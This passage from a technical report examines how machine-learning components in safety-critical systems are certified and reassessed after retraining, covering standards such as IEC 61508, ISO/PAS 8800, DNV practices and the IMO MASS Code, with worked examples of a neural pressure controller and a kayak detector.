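Suppose a company with 40 AI projects holds the certificate, and one of its products is the pressure controller. Its procedure requires each project leader to list gaps in the training data, and a manager then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The controller's project leader writes that the data contain few slugs of liquid. The manager knows that slugs cause only 1% of disturbances at the test wells and accepts the risk. But the network fails in 5% of slugs, which makes it dangerous on a platform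 with ageing wells.

An auditor who samples five of the 40 projects has a one in eight chance of choosing this one. Even then, the auditor finds a completed form signed by the right manager. The company followed its procedure and deserves its certificate, but the controller is still unsafe.

A good auditor might ask why the manager expected the customer's wells to resemble the test wells. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, makes that question more likely by setting requirements for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI. But the auditor does not test the network. The certificate is more useful to a buyer after something goes wrong, because the company must then look for the cause and check whether other projects have the same problem.

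### Certifying a component or qualifying a technology

A certificate under IEC 61508 provides much more information about the product. For the logic unit in the shutdown system, the assessor examines the design, the hardware failure rates and the development records. The supplier also provides a safety manual with conditions of use, such as how often to test the unit. The certificate covers particular hardware and software versions. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from an independent organisation, while at SIL 1 an independent person in the same company is enough. The supplier of the controller's neural network cannot get an equivalent certificate yet because there is no complete standard for assessing the network.

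Technology qualification under DNV-RP-A203 is for equipment that existing standards do not cover. The team defines what the technology must do and under what conditions, identifies which parts are new, analyses how they could fail, plans tests for those failures, and judges the results. For the hydrogen forecast, the team could restrict the conditions to leak rates of up to 1.0 gram per second, but the qualification would then exclude larger, more dangerous leaks.

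Markussen and colleagues warn that AI will challenge this method because repeating a test may give different results. The pressure controller largely avoids this problem because its network is frozen. The problem is more serious for a language model that chooses its words partly at random. A team qualifying such a model would have to repeat each test many times and set a limit on how often the model may fail.

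Qualification also depends heavily on who carries it out. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, all from DNV, report that early autonomous ship projects relied on case-by-case qualification, which took a great deal of engineering work and led to inconsistent interpretations of what safety required.

### Approving an autonomous ship

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, known as the MASS Code. Flag states have been able to use it since 1 July. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

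The Code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships, so it does not cover the passenger ferry in the previous section. It applies to single functions as well as whole ships, so a fully crewed cargo ship with one autonomous function can come under it if the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

Approval has five steps: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The central document is the concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, where and in what conditions it will operate, and which tasks people will still do. The flag state or a classification society it recognises then issues a MASS Safety Certificate. A shore centre that operates the ship needs a separate certificate for each ship it controls. During the test phase, the flag state can issue provisional certificates for a limited time and area. Simulation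 can support the tests but should not replace full-scale trials.

Suppose a small coastal cargo ship uses the ferry's kayak detector, which the supplier tested only in visibility of at least 200 metres. Under the Code, each autonomous system should have defined operating conditions and detect whether it is still within them. Relying on the harbour forecast would not meet this expectation, because nothing on board would detect that fog had drifted in. If the fog took the whole ship outside its permitted conditions, the ship should enter a planned fallback state, such as slowing down or stopping.

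The Code is less clear about neural networks. Under it, software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes", which nobody can fully achieve for a large network. But the Code links this to staff having an appropriate understanding, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documents, so a flag state could accept good records instead of a full explanation. For software quality, the Code refers to eight documents or series, including IEC 61508, but none is specifically about AI. Its overall criterion is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but it gives no figure for that level.

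IMO intends to make the Code mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announces that a working group will start planning in December 2026 for a phase of gathering experience. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the committee recognised that it may have to revisit this timetable, and it can adopt the mandatory code before the experience phase is complete.

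### What classification societies ask

DNV published its first guideline on autonomous ships, DNV-CG-0264, in 2018. Since January 2025, it has also offered class notations called AROS, for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships. A notation is a label in the ship's class record showing that the ship meets additional rules. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes a risk-based process that qualifies first the concept and then the systems, and a set of functional requirements. DNV can also assess the safety of a pilot phase, which one of its engineers says lets a developer "try and fail in a safe way".

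The notation records which function is autonomous, how much people are involved and where they are. In DNV's example, AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC), the ship's navigation system gives advice in parts of the voyage (decision support) and acts under human supervision in others (supervised autonomy), and people on board or ashore can control it (hybrid control). The label doesn't show whether the system contains a neural network or only hand-written rules, so an approver has to check the supporting documents.

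The French classification society Bureau Veritas deals with learned components directly in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). The guidelines recommend that a supplier submit a description of the intended operation, assessments of risk and bias, evidence on the data and on the model's development and evaluation, and plans for monitoring and maintenance. They also cover reassessing the risks later. They are only recommendations, and they exclude language models and the integration of a learned system into a larger one. Excluding integration leaves out errors like the one with the harbour forecast, where the supplier's own tests were sound.

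Bureau Veritas defines validation as comparing versions of a model and choosing the best, while IMO uses the word to mean proving that a ship is safe in real operation. A supplier could therefore validate its detector by Bureau Veritas's definition long before anyone installs it on a ship.

ABS, the American classification society, published a guide to autonomous and remote control functions in 2021. Under the guide, a risk assessment determines the requirements for each function, so a learned component must meet stricter requirements if the function it serves can do more harm. Kei (2026), an ABS vice president, writes in *MASS Momentum* that autonomy is a continuum that still relies on people, on board or ashore. A supplier that wants to sell the same detector to customers of all three societies would do well to prepare the Bureau Veritas documents first, because they concern the model itself,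 and then add the analysis of the whole ship for DNV and ABS.

### DNV as author, seller and adviser

DNV writes practices for AI, sells assurance based on them and advises the authorities that decide what companies must do. When it launched its practices in 2023, DNV described customers who struggled to show that their AI was trustworthy, and called itself "uniquely positioned to add value".

The roles are especially close in shipping. According to DNV, the team that approves autonomous vessels also published the 2018 guideline and advises flag states in IMO's discussions of the MASS Code. DNV says its third-party verification supports both the flag state and the company seeking approval.

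Few people have experience approving real ships, and those who do know which requirements work. But DNV earns more if companies need more checks. Its claim that each new data point could invalidate a certificate was overstated, and it also gave companies a reason to buy continuous assurance.

DNV's advice to Havtil does not seem intended to sell its services, because the independent barriers that Markussen and colleagues favour would leave DNV less AI to assure. However, their report states that no third party may rely on its contents and that DNV has no duty of care to third parties. A platform owner who follows the advice therefore remains responsible for the result.

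DNV has safeguards, but they are limited. A DNV engineer says that, as a classification society, it has "no desire to push autonomy for the sake of autonomy", but nobody outside DNV can check that intent. DNV has separate teams for research and approval, but the approval team applies a guideline that it wrote itself. DNV also sends its class rules to a hearing before publication, as it did for the 92 documents in its July 2026 edition.

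IMO audits the societies' construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers. In May 2026, it confirmed that the rules of DNV and 13 other organisations still conform. The audits do not cover rules for autonomous functions, but a similar audit of AROS would be a natural addition once the MASS Code becomes mandatory.

The international rules on certification bodies are stricter for management systems. A body that helped a client design its system normally has to wait at least two years before certifying it. The platform owner can apply the same principle by contract. If DNV helps write the assurance case, another organisation should review it.

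### Retraining the pressure controller

Suppose the owner approved the pressure controller based on two sets of tests. The network passed 299 tests with slugs, which support a failure probability below 1% for slugs, and 2,995 tests with other disturbances, which support a failure probability below 0.1% for those. The platform has one disturbance a week, and the safety calculation allows 0.1 dangerous controller faults a year, or about 0.0019 per disturbance. The tests support a failure probability within this limit as long as slugs cause no more than 10% of disturbances, and the assurance case states that assumption.

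To detect drift, the team counts slugs with a level sensor that the network does not control. At approval, slugs caused 1% of disturbances. The team sets an alarm for two or more slugs among the 13 disturbances in a quarter, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of quarters. When the share of slugs rises to 20% as the wells age, the alarm has a 77% chance of sounding in the first quarter and a 95% chance within two. The controller could run outside its assumption for half a year before the team finds out.

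More frequent monitoring would not help much, because the team is waiting for rare events. Keeping too short a record would make the problem worse. For example, the MASS Code sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for ships' logs, and a 30-day log would cover only about four disturbances if they happened weekly.

**Assessing the change.** The team first checks the level sensor, since a faulty sensor could report false slugs, and retraining the network on those reports would teach it to respond to a fault. If the slugs are real, the evidence now supports only a limit of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0028 failures per disturbance, or about 0.15 a year. With the operator's factor of 10 and a shutdown system that only just achieves 100, the separator could rupture once in about 6,900 years, which misses the owner's target of once in 10,000. A shutdown system with a factor of 200 would still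 meet the target, which is a good reason to include some margin at the start.

The team may not have to retrain the network. It could run more slug tests on the existing one, and 998 tests without a failure would support a failure probability below 0.3%. If the network failed six of them, the owner would switch to a conventional controller, lose the extra production for a while, and ask for a new network.

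**Retraining and rerunning the tests.** The developers add recorded and simulated slugs to the training data. They keep the older data because a network trained only on recent events can lose what it learned before. They then test the retrained network on 998 new slug disturbances and 2,995 new disturbances of other kinds. At ten minutes each, these 3,993 simulations would take one computer about 28 days, or 20 computers about 33 hours.

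The new network might pass every slug test but fail one with a blocked gas outlet, which the old network handled. An average would hide this failure, so the team examines each cause separately and rejects the new network. The team also counts how often each version pushes the pressure to the shutdown limit, because a network that never causes a rupture in the simulator can still place more demands on the shutdown system.

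When a version of the network passes, the team can run it beside the conventional controller without letting it move the valve. The team can then check whether the network reads the live sensors correctly and whether any of its commands look strange, but not how well it controls the pressure, because the pressure responds to the conventional controller.

**Updating the argument.** The team replaces the old test results and changes the assumption about slugs, since the new evidence supports the limit of 0.1 faults a year until slugs cause about 45% of disturbances. The team resets the alarm to match, and an independent reviewer checks that the new results belong to the version the owner will install. If the team left the old 10% limit in the document, the next engineer would either stop a controller that is safe enough or learn to ignore that limit.

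**Releasing the model or rolling it back.** The owner installs the network during a planned stop and decides beforehand what would lead to its removal, such as any pressure above 75 bar. If the network is removed, the owner has to return to the conventional controller. Software teams usually restore the previous version after a bad release, but the old network failed its slug tests and the wells are still producing slugs. The conventional controller therefore has to stay installed, tested and familiar to the operators.

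### What each document requires after a change

| Document | What triggers action | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A modification to a safety-related system | Impact analysis, a return to the earliest affected phase, and repeated tests |
| TR 5469 | Drift, incidents or a new model | Monitoring, feedback and tests, as advice only |
| DNV's practices | Changes to the model, the data or the operating conditions | Updated evidence and a new look at the risks |
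| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | A new conformity assessment |
| MASS Code | A major modification, or a change to the concept of operations | An extra survey, or a repeat of the affected part of the risk assessment |

IEC 61508 has the most detailed procedure for software changes. The team must analyse what a change to safety-related software could affect before making it. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the 2010 edition highly recommends validating the complete system again. This is sensible for a neural network at any SIL, since retraining can change every output.

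But only a modification triggers the procedure, and nobody modified the controller when the wells began to produce slugs. IEC 61511 partly fills this gap for process plants. It requires the operator to compare how often the shutdown system has to act with the rate assumed in the safety calculation. This would eventually reveal the drift, but if the assumed rate is one demand in 100 years, there is very little data to compare.

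TR 5469, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, lists drift among the problems of verification and validation, and covers monitoring and incident feedback in the same clause. Its limit on learning during operation keeps the network from changing but does not address changes in the wells.

DNV covers drift most directly. In 2023 it called for assurance at least as often as the system changes, and in 2026 it added real-time monitoring. It counts shifts in data and operating conditions among the changes that matter, so the slugs would require action even if nobody changed the network. DNV does not specify in its announcements how much new evidence a given change needs, so the team still has to do a calculation like the one above.

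Under the EU AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. If the team describes its retraining procedure in advance, including the data sources, tests and pass marks, retraining that follows the procedure would normally need no new assessment. Retraining the controller to manage a second separator would probably need one. If the platform owner makes a substantial modification without the supplier, the owner takes on the provider's duties.

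The MASS Code fits retraining least well. Its examples of major modifications include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A retrained kayak detector can be compatible, secure and stable, and still miss more kayaks than before. The Code also calls for the owner to review the concept of operations after software changes, but the risk assessment has to be repeated only if that concept changes. A shipowner could argue that a retrained detector does the same job in the same place, so it needs neither a survey nor a new risk assessment. The Code allows the flag state to prevent this by making approval conditional on new tests after every retraining.

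### Who pays and what goes wrong

The platform owner pays for repeated checks, either directly or through the supplier's price, but the form of the contract affects how well they are done. A supplier that retrains for a fixed annual fee earns more by calling each change minor, while one that charges by the day earns more by testing too much. Outside reviewers, including DNV, have the same incentives. A contract that sets the tests and pass marks in advance and prices each cycle separately avoids both problems.

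Computers can run thousands of simulations with little human effort, but people still have to examine the failures, revise the argument and review it. If that takes 30 working days per version, retraining every quarter uses 120 days a year, more than half of one engineer's time. An owner with ten similar platforms can share some of the work across them, but their wells age differently, so each platform needs its own monitoring and perhaps its own network. For a single platform, retraining when an assumption fails is usually better than retraining every quarter.

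The cost encourages people to divide a large change into small ones. Suppose the team accepts any new version whose estimated failure probability is at most 5% higher than the previous version's. After ten updates, the probability can be 63% higher than the one the owner approved, although every update passed. The team should therefore compare each version with both the approved limit and the previous version.

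Sometimes a change is safe in itself, but nobody tells the people who approved the system. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how serious this can be, although it contained no learned component. An early safety analysis described a flight control function that could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key certification staff at the American regulator did not know. The function relied on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

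Such a change is harder to notice in a retrained neural network. On the 737 MAX, an engineer could have compared the old limit of 0.6 degrees with the new one of 2.5. Two versions of a neural network differ in thousands or millions of numbers, none of which a reviewer can interpret, and a supplier with remote access can replace one version with the other overnight. The platform owner should block remote installation and have the control system reject any model file that does not match the one in the current assurance case.

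## Whether one widely recognised standard is feasible

If a supplier sells the same machine-learning component, such as a camera that detects people, to a shipyard, a warehouse and a carmaker, it has to show three times that the component is safe. The approvers use different documents and sometimes give the same word different meanings. A single standard that they all accepted would save much of this work, but it is unclear whether anyone can write one.

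### Four tests of recognition

A standard for learned components would deserve to be called widely recognised if it passed four tests:

- It states requirements, so an assessor can name the one that a developer failed to meet.
- Regulators refer to it.
- Companies and authorities in several sectors accept it.
- Independent assessors who examine the same system reach the same verdict.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done, even if the text is only informative, meaning it contains no requirements. But an assessor cannot fail a system for not following informative text.

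A standard can become very influential when a regulator refers to it. For example, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), companies will look to standards to find out what counts as an "effective" level of human oversight under the EU AI Act.

Agreement between assessors is the hardest test to measure. Suppose two assessors each approve 80% of the systems they see. If each approved systems at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, they have achieved (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 69%, of the possible improvement over chance, a measure known as Cohen's kappa. No published trial appears to have measured this agreement for a learned safety component, although giving ten assessors the same file on a pressure controller would cost little compared with writing a standard.

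| Test | IEC 61508 | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | DNV-RP-0671 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated requirements | Yes, but few suit learned behaviour | Planned for Part 1 | Yes, on the assurance process | Yes, on the organisation |
| Reference by regulators | Yes, including Havtil and IMO | Not yet | None known | No presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
| Acceptance in several sectors | Yes | Intended | Mainly in industries that DNV serves | Open to any sector, but new |
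| Same verdict from assessors | Plausible for hardware, untested for neural networks | Unknown | Doubtful, because teams choose their own claims | Plausible, but only about management |

IEC 61508 comes closest, though its standing comes from its use with conventional equipment. ISO/IEC 42001 could eventually pass all four tests, but only as a standard for organisations. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, reports that evidence of ISO/IEC 42001's adoption is still limited because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

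### Reasons to expect a single standard

IEC 61508 is a precedent for a widely recognised standard, since industries with little in common have built on it. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), who assesses safety equipment for the certification company exida, traces the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, back to IEC 61508.

IEC 61508 is a weaker precedent for a single AI standard than it seems. Aviation has its own software standard, DO-178C, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that industries use different names for their integrity levels. IEC 61508 also relies on a distinction that engineers accept. According to O'Brien, assessors judge hardware quantitatively and software by the quality of the development work. Neural networks do not fit this distinction, because they are software but developers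 have to establish their performance with statistical tests. A standard for neural networks would therefore have to build a new consensus among assessors.

Supporters can also point out that the standards bodies already share terms and ideas about the life cycle. For example, ISO's specification on AI in road vehicles takes its AI definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, except where they conflict with safety terms, and adapts several concepts from TR 5469.

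But standards may use the same word to mean different things. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin found that TR 5469 defines neither term and that other IEC documents contain three different definitions of "algorithm". Ladkin also argues that the description does not fit adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself during use. In the 1990s, NASA flew an MD-11 airliner using engine thrust alone, as if its control surfaces had failed. A neural network translated the pilot's usual commands into thrust and kept learning in flight. It output commands rather than predictions, and it was the controller itself, not a store of knowledge used by a separate controller.

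This objection proves less than Ladkin intends. Ladkin concedes that prediction is only an example in TR 5469, and an engineer can treat the network's parameters as the model and the code that multiplies them as the algorithm. Learning in flight is a bigger obstacle, because TR 5469 allows learning during operation only at level D. Still, if an experienced critic and the committee can read "model" and "algorithm" so differently, two assessors can too, so a single standard would need its own definitions of such words.

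The remaining argument for feasibility is that industry wants one burden of proof. Kindermann expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, and that a company might one day have to explain why it did not use AI that could have prevented an accident. Clear rules would help in both cases. Companies are also investing in solving the problem. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a project with a budget of €34.5 million that runs until February 2028. Its 24 partners include Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Bosch, a federal road research institute and TÜV AI.Lab.

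Despite this demand, one standard may not be feasible because the parties want different things from it. A supplier benefits from a standard that requires little proof, an assessor from one that requires a lot of assessment, and an operator from one that prevents accidents. Most of the project's partners come from the German car industry, so its work is more likely to produce agreement among carmakers than a standard for oil platforms.

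### Reasons to doubt it

Nobody knows how to show that some learned models are safe enough. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models with the hazard rate allowed at SIL 4, which is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Accuracy is a share of decisions and a hazard rate counts events per hour, so comparing them requires an assumption about how often the model faces a hazard. If a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses 1% of obstacles, there are 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, a thousand times the limit. According to the paper, railways currently do not use AI for such tasks.

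People close to the work share this doubt. In an abstract for a talk on TS 22440, exida acknowledges that the process is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or crucial ones have yet to be discovered.

This limits what a standard could permit, but the committee could still write one. It could require that a class III model, for which no adequate methods are known, receive no safety credit and have independent protection behind it. The supplier of an obstacle detector would dislike this rule, but it is clear and every assessor could apply it in the same way.

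*No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2025), presented at a reliability conference in Turin that November, states a negative conclusion in its title. The subtitle describes the paper as an investigation into TR 5469. A finding about TR 5469 would not settle the matter for TS 22440, which, unlike TR 5469, is meant to set requirements.

Critics can also object that acceptable evidence depends on the application. Under AMLAS, the York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, a safety argument is meaningful only in the context of the wider system and its use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) repeats this principle. A test that satisfies a warehouse owner may therefore be of little use to a shipowner.

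That is true of the verdict, but less true of the measurements behind it. O’Brien gives a formula that separates the two:

λ_O = Σ λ(x) · p_O(x)

Here, x is a set of conditions, λ(x) is the component's failure rate in those conditions, and p_O(x) is how likely they are in operating domain O. The supplier can measure λ(x) once, and each customer can supply its own p_O(x). The table applies this to a person detector invented for illustration.

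| Conditions | People missed | Share of encounters in a warehouse | Share of encounters on a ship's deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.1% | 95% | 60% |
| Dust or spray | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| Fog | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| All conditions | | 0.195% missed | 1.66% missed |

The detector misses more than eight times as many people on deck as in the warehouse, so the warehouse owner could reasonably accept it and the shipowner reject it. Both could still use the same test report, but only if the list of conditions is complete and each condition means the same thing in both places. Dust in a warehouse and salt spray on a lens may affect a camera differently, in which case the supplier would have to test them separately.

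The last objection is that standards take much longer to develop than new AI models. The second and third editions of IEC 61508 will probably be about 17 years apart, and TS 22440 is still a draft, while AI developers release new kinds of model within months. Faster publication helps only partly. ISO published its specification on AI in road vehicles in December 2024, and by June 2026 *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) had found the specification's solutions incomplete for large language models in vehicles. The specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour agrees with human values.

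A committee can reduce this problem by separating duties from techniques. For example, the duty to test the exact version that the customer will install applies to any model, from a straight line fitted to pump data to types not yet invented. The testing techniques can go into an annex or a separate document that the committee revises more often. However, the more general the duties, the more room assessors have to disagree about whether a developer has fulfilled them.

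### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

The car industry is a good test case because it already has a published AI safety specification, ISO/PAS 8800, and two established standards that the specification must work with. The three documents cover different reasons a car might hit a pedestrian.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed brake computer. Analysts start from a description of what the car should do and look for departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of an automated car driving into a pothole at full speed. If nobody has specified that the car must slow down for potholes, this is not a malfunction, and the analysis will miss it.

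ISO 21448 covers cases in which every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, glare may hide a pedestrian from a camera that has no fault. The standard requires developers to search for conditions that trigger such failures, and to keep searching once the car is on the road.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It adds a model of how errors in AI arise, a life cycle for AI safety, and a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI system. It also covers the safety analysis of data sets, confidence in the software used for training, and the approval of retrained models. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448 in one respect, because it covers an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance and does not need camera or radar data about the surroundings.

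*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says developers should derive the requirements from sources including the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses discovered in operation. For instance, a kayak detector's failure in fog would lead to a new requirement for the next version.

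In the introduction to its specification, ISO concedes that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure a low enough risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the result as a methodological gap. For example, developers must generate artificial edge cases, but the specification does not explain how to verify and quantify what those cases show.

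This makes it hard for ISO/PAS 8800 to pass the fourth test. O'Brien welcomes the freedom it gives companies to develop their own techniques, but says there is no agreement yet on how to demonstrate an acceptable level of risk. O'Brien's employer sells help with this problem, but an assessor's admission that the criteria are unsettled is still good evidence that assessors could reach different verdicts.

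### A battery gauge with two sets of rules

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried combining ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 on a neural network that estimates a car battery's state of charge (how full it is). If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

The study uses a safety cage, a simple monitor that reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before it leads to overheating. ISO 26262 covers the monitor and the car's other conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. ISO 21448 does not apply, because the gauge uses no complex sensors. This division is the study's most useful result for standardisation, because an assessor can use it to see which rules apply to which part.

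Skoglund and colleagues tested how a published network reacts to faulty inputs. The network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The computer stores each reading as 64 binary digits, or bits. They fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge and compared the estimates with those from the original data. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, 372 cases in total.

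Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and then temperature. But when a bit was stuck at 0, the temperature data changed most. An assessor who looked only at the size of the data errors would therefore have focused on the temperature sensor instead of the voltage sensor.

Some faults also stayed hidden for a long time. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimates remained correct until the charge fell below about 44%. The software scales each input to a value between 0 and 1, and bit 11 is already 1 for any value from 0.5 up to 1, so the fault changes nothing in that range. At 0.4 the bit should be 0, and setting it to 1 multiplies the value by four, to 1.6. Checking that every input lies between 0 and 1 would catch this fault, but it would miss one that holds bit 3 at 0, because that turns 0.4 into a permitted value very close to zero.

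Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor must detect such faults, but they leave its evaluation to future work. This is a serious gap because the monitor relies on voltage, the input whose faults disturb the network most. One bad voltage signal could therefore cause errors in both the monitor and the network, like the shared pressure sensor on the platform. The network was also trained on only six discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while the battery charges. The study sets no limit on how wrong an estimate may be, so two assessors could read the same results and disagree about whether the gauge is safe.

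### Who divides the risk target

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes performance requirements for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. The specification relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to derive these requirements from the acceptable risk for the whole car. Werling and colleagues argue that those two standards do not explain how to do this for a car that drives itself without constant supervision.

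The problem is manageable while the driver remains in charge. In one example, a lane-keeping system, a simple limiter prevents violent steering, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. One failure in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and road tests can demonstrate such a rate. In BMW's traffic-jam system, the driver is allowed to look away, so the car needs a far lower failure rate, and somebody has to divide that rate among the cameras, the other sensors and the software.

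The objection does not rule out a single standard, although it is fair and ISO confirms its factual basis by placing hazard analysis outside the specification's scope. The platform team could divide its target among several barriers because closing a valve makes the process safe, whereas a car in moving traffic has no equally simple safe state. A general standard can set out the arithmetic for dividing a target, but each sector has to decide which protective measures it can rely on.

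### From cars to spacecraft

Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), from the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, recommend the road-vehicle specification for other industries in their European Space Agency (ESA) conference paper, *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. They argue that relatively little of the specification is unique to cars, so aerospace, rail and nuclear companies could use it until they have standards of their own.

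The contents list supports them, because most chapters cover subjects such as data, testing and assurance arguments. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, provides better evidence. It used the machine learning life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 to outline how to develop a dependable person detector for industrial settings, and illustrated the steps with its own development work. So at least the process transfers to another sector.

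The parts that depend on ISO 26262 will transfer less easily. A carmaker can rely on a driver in some systems and can recall a faulty car, but a satellite operator usually can't do either. An aerospace company could therefore adopt the chapters on data and arguments, but would still need its own targets and fallback measures.

The European space sector wrote its own guidance through ECSS, a joint effort of ESA, national space agencies and industry associations to develop common standards. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) appeared in November, a month before ISO/PAS 8800. By then, ESA had carried out or started more than 300 studies on uses of AI, but neither ESA nor other space agencies had a finished standard for qualifying it, so each project had to define its own.

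The handbook contains guidelines, not requirements, and excludes criticality category A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. For other software, it recommends a safety cage like the one around the battery gauge. TR 5469 describes the same kind of design, so experts in several sectors now favour putting a simple, checkable function around a learned one.

The handbook also shows why a universal pass mark would be a mistake. The F1 score combines the share of real events that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. As a rule of thumb, the handbook treats a score above 0.9 as very good and advises developers to discard a model that scores below 0.8. A model that finds 90% of faults, and is right in 90% of its reports, scores 0.9 but still misses one fault in ten. That may be fine for sorting satellite images, but a barrier on a gas platform with the same miss rate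 would provide a risk reduction factor of only 10. ECSS notes that the acceptable score depends heavily on the application and how critical it is.

### A common core with sector documents

Car and space experts have thus arrived at similar ways of working but let individual projects set the pass marks. This suggests a compromise between one complete standard and a separate one for every industry. A common core would contain what all sectors can share, and each sector would add a shorter document with its own hazards and limits. The table shows one possible division.

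| Subject | Common core | Sector document |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | One definition each of "model", "algorithm" and "validation" | Names of local equipment and roles |
| Assurance case | Elements that every case must contain | Hazards that every case must address |
| Tests | How to count independent tests and report results by condition | Which conditions to test and how often they occur |
| Risk target | How to divide a target among independent parts | Tolerable risk and available safe states |
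| Retraining | Which evidence to renew | Who must approve the new version |

The plan for TS 22440 already resembles the middle column, because DIN describes Part 1 as a companion to existing functional safety standards. It could also gain recognition indirectly if the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps its reference to TS 22440 and Havtil's guidelines move to that edition. TS 22440 would then matter offshore even if Havtil never names it.

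Sector committees are working on the items in the other column. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposal, registered in May 2026, to specify the operating domain of autonomous ships. Such a specification could list the kinds of fog in which the supplier of a kayak detector should test it, without needing to repeat how to test a neural network.

Some early evidence suggests that a shared approach can work. SAFEXPLAIN, a research project on AI for critical systems, applied its technology to examples from cars, rail and space. HiPEAC's announcement of a demonstration, *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), calls them "toy examples". They can show that one method describes three different systems, but no approver had to rely on the result for anyone's safety.

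A common core would still have two weaknesses. The first is that a certificate based on it might not remain valid once a component is adapted to a sector. Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further for a particular task. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. As with the retrained pressure controller, the supplier has to run the tests again, although it can reuse its procedures and test tools. The core would therefore save the most work for components that don't change from one customer to the next.

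The other weakness is that sector committees may write their own core anyway. ISO's list of new work items for February 2026 includes proposals for two new parts of PAS 8800, one covering definitions and concepts and the other general requirements. Both subjects belong in a common core. If the car committee and the group behind TS 22440 define the same terms separately, a supplier to both industries will again need a glossary. The two groups could avoid this by agreeing on one text that PAS 8800 would refer to.

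A common core looks feasible for frozen components in classes I and II with existing methods. It could pass the first three tests within a few years if the committees finish their work and regulators refer to it. The fourth test needs the trial that nobody seems to have run. Before publishing the final text, the committees could give several assessors the same files, find the clauses that lead to different verdicts, and rewrite them.

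In offshore petroleum, the joint guidelines that Markussen and colleagues recommend could serve as the sector document. They would need to state which hazards a learned pressure controller must cover, how much credit to give an operator's response, and which changes in the wells require new tests. This work need not wait for TS 22440, because operators already know most of what is needed about their wells and shutdown systems.
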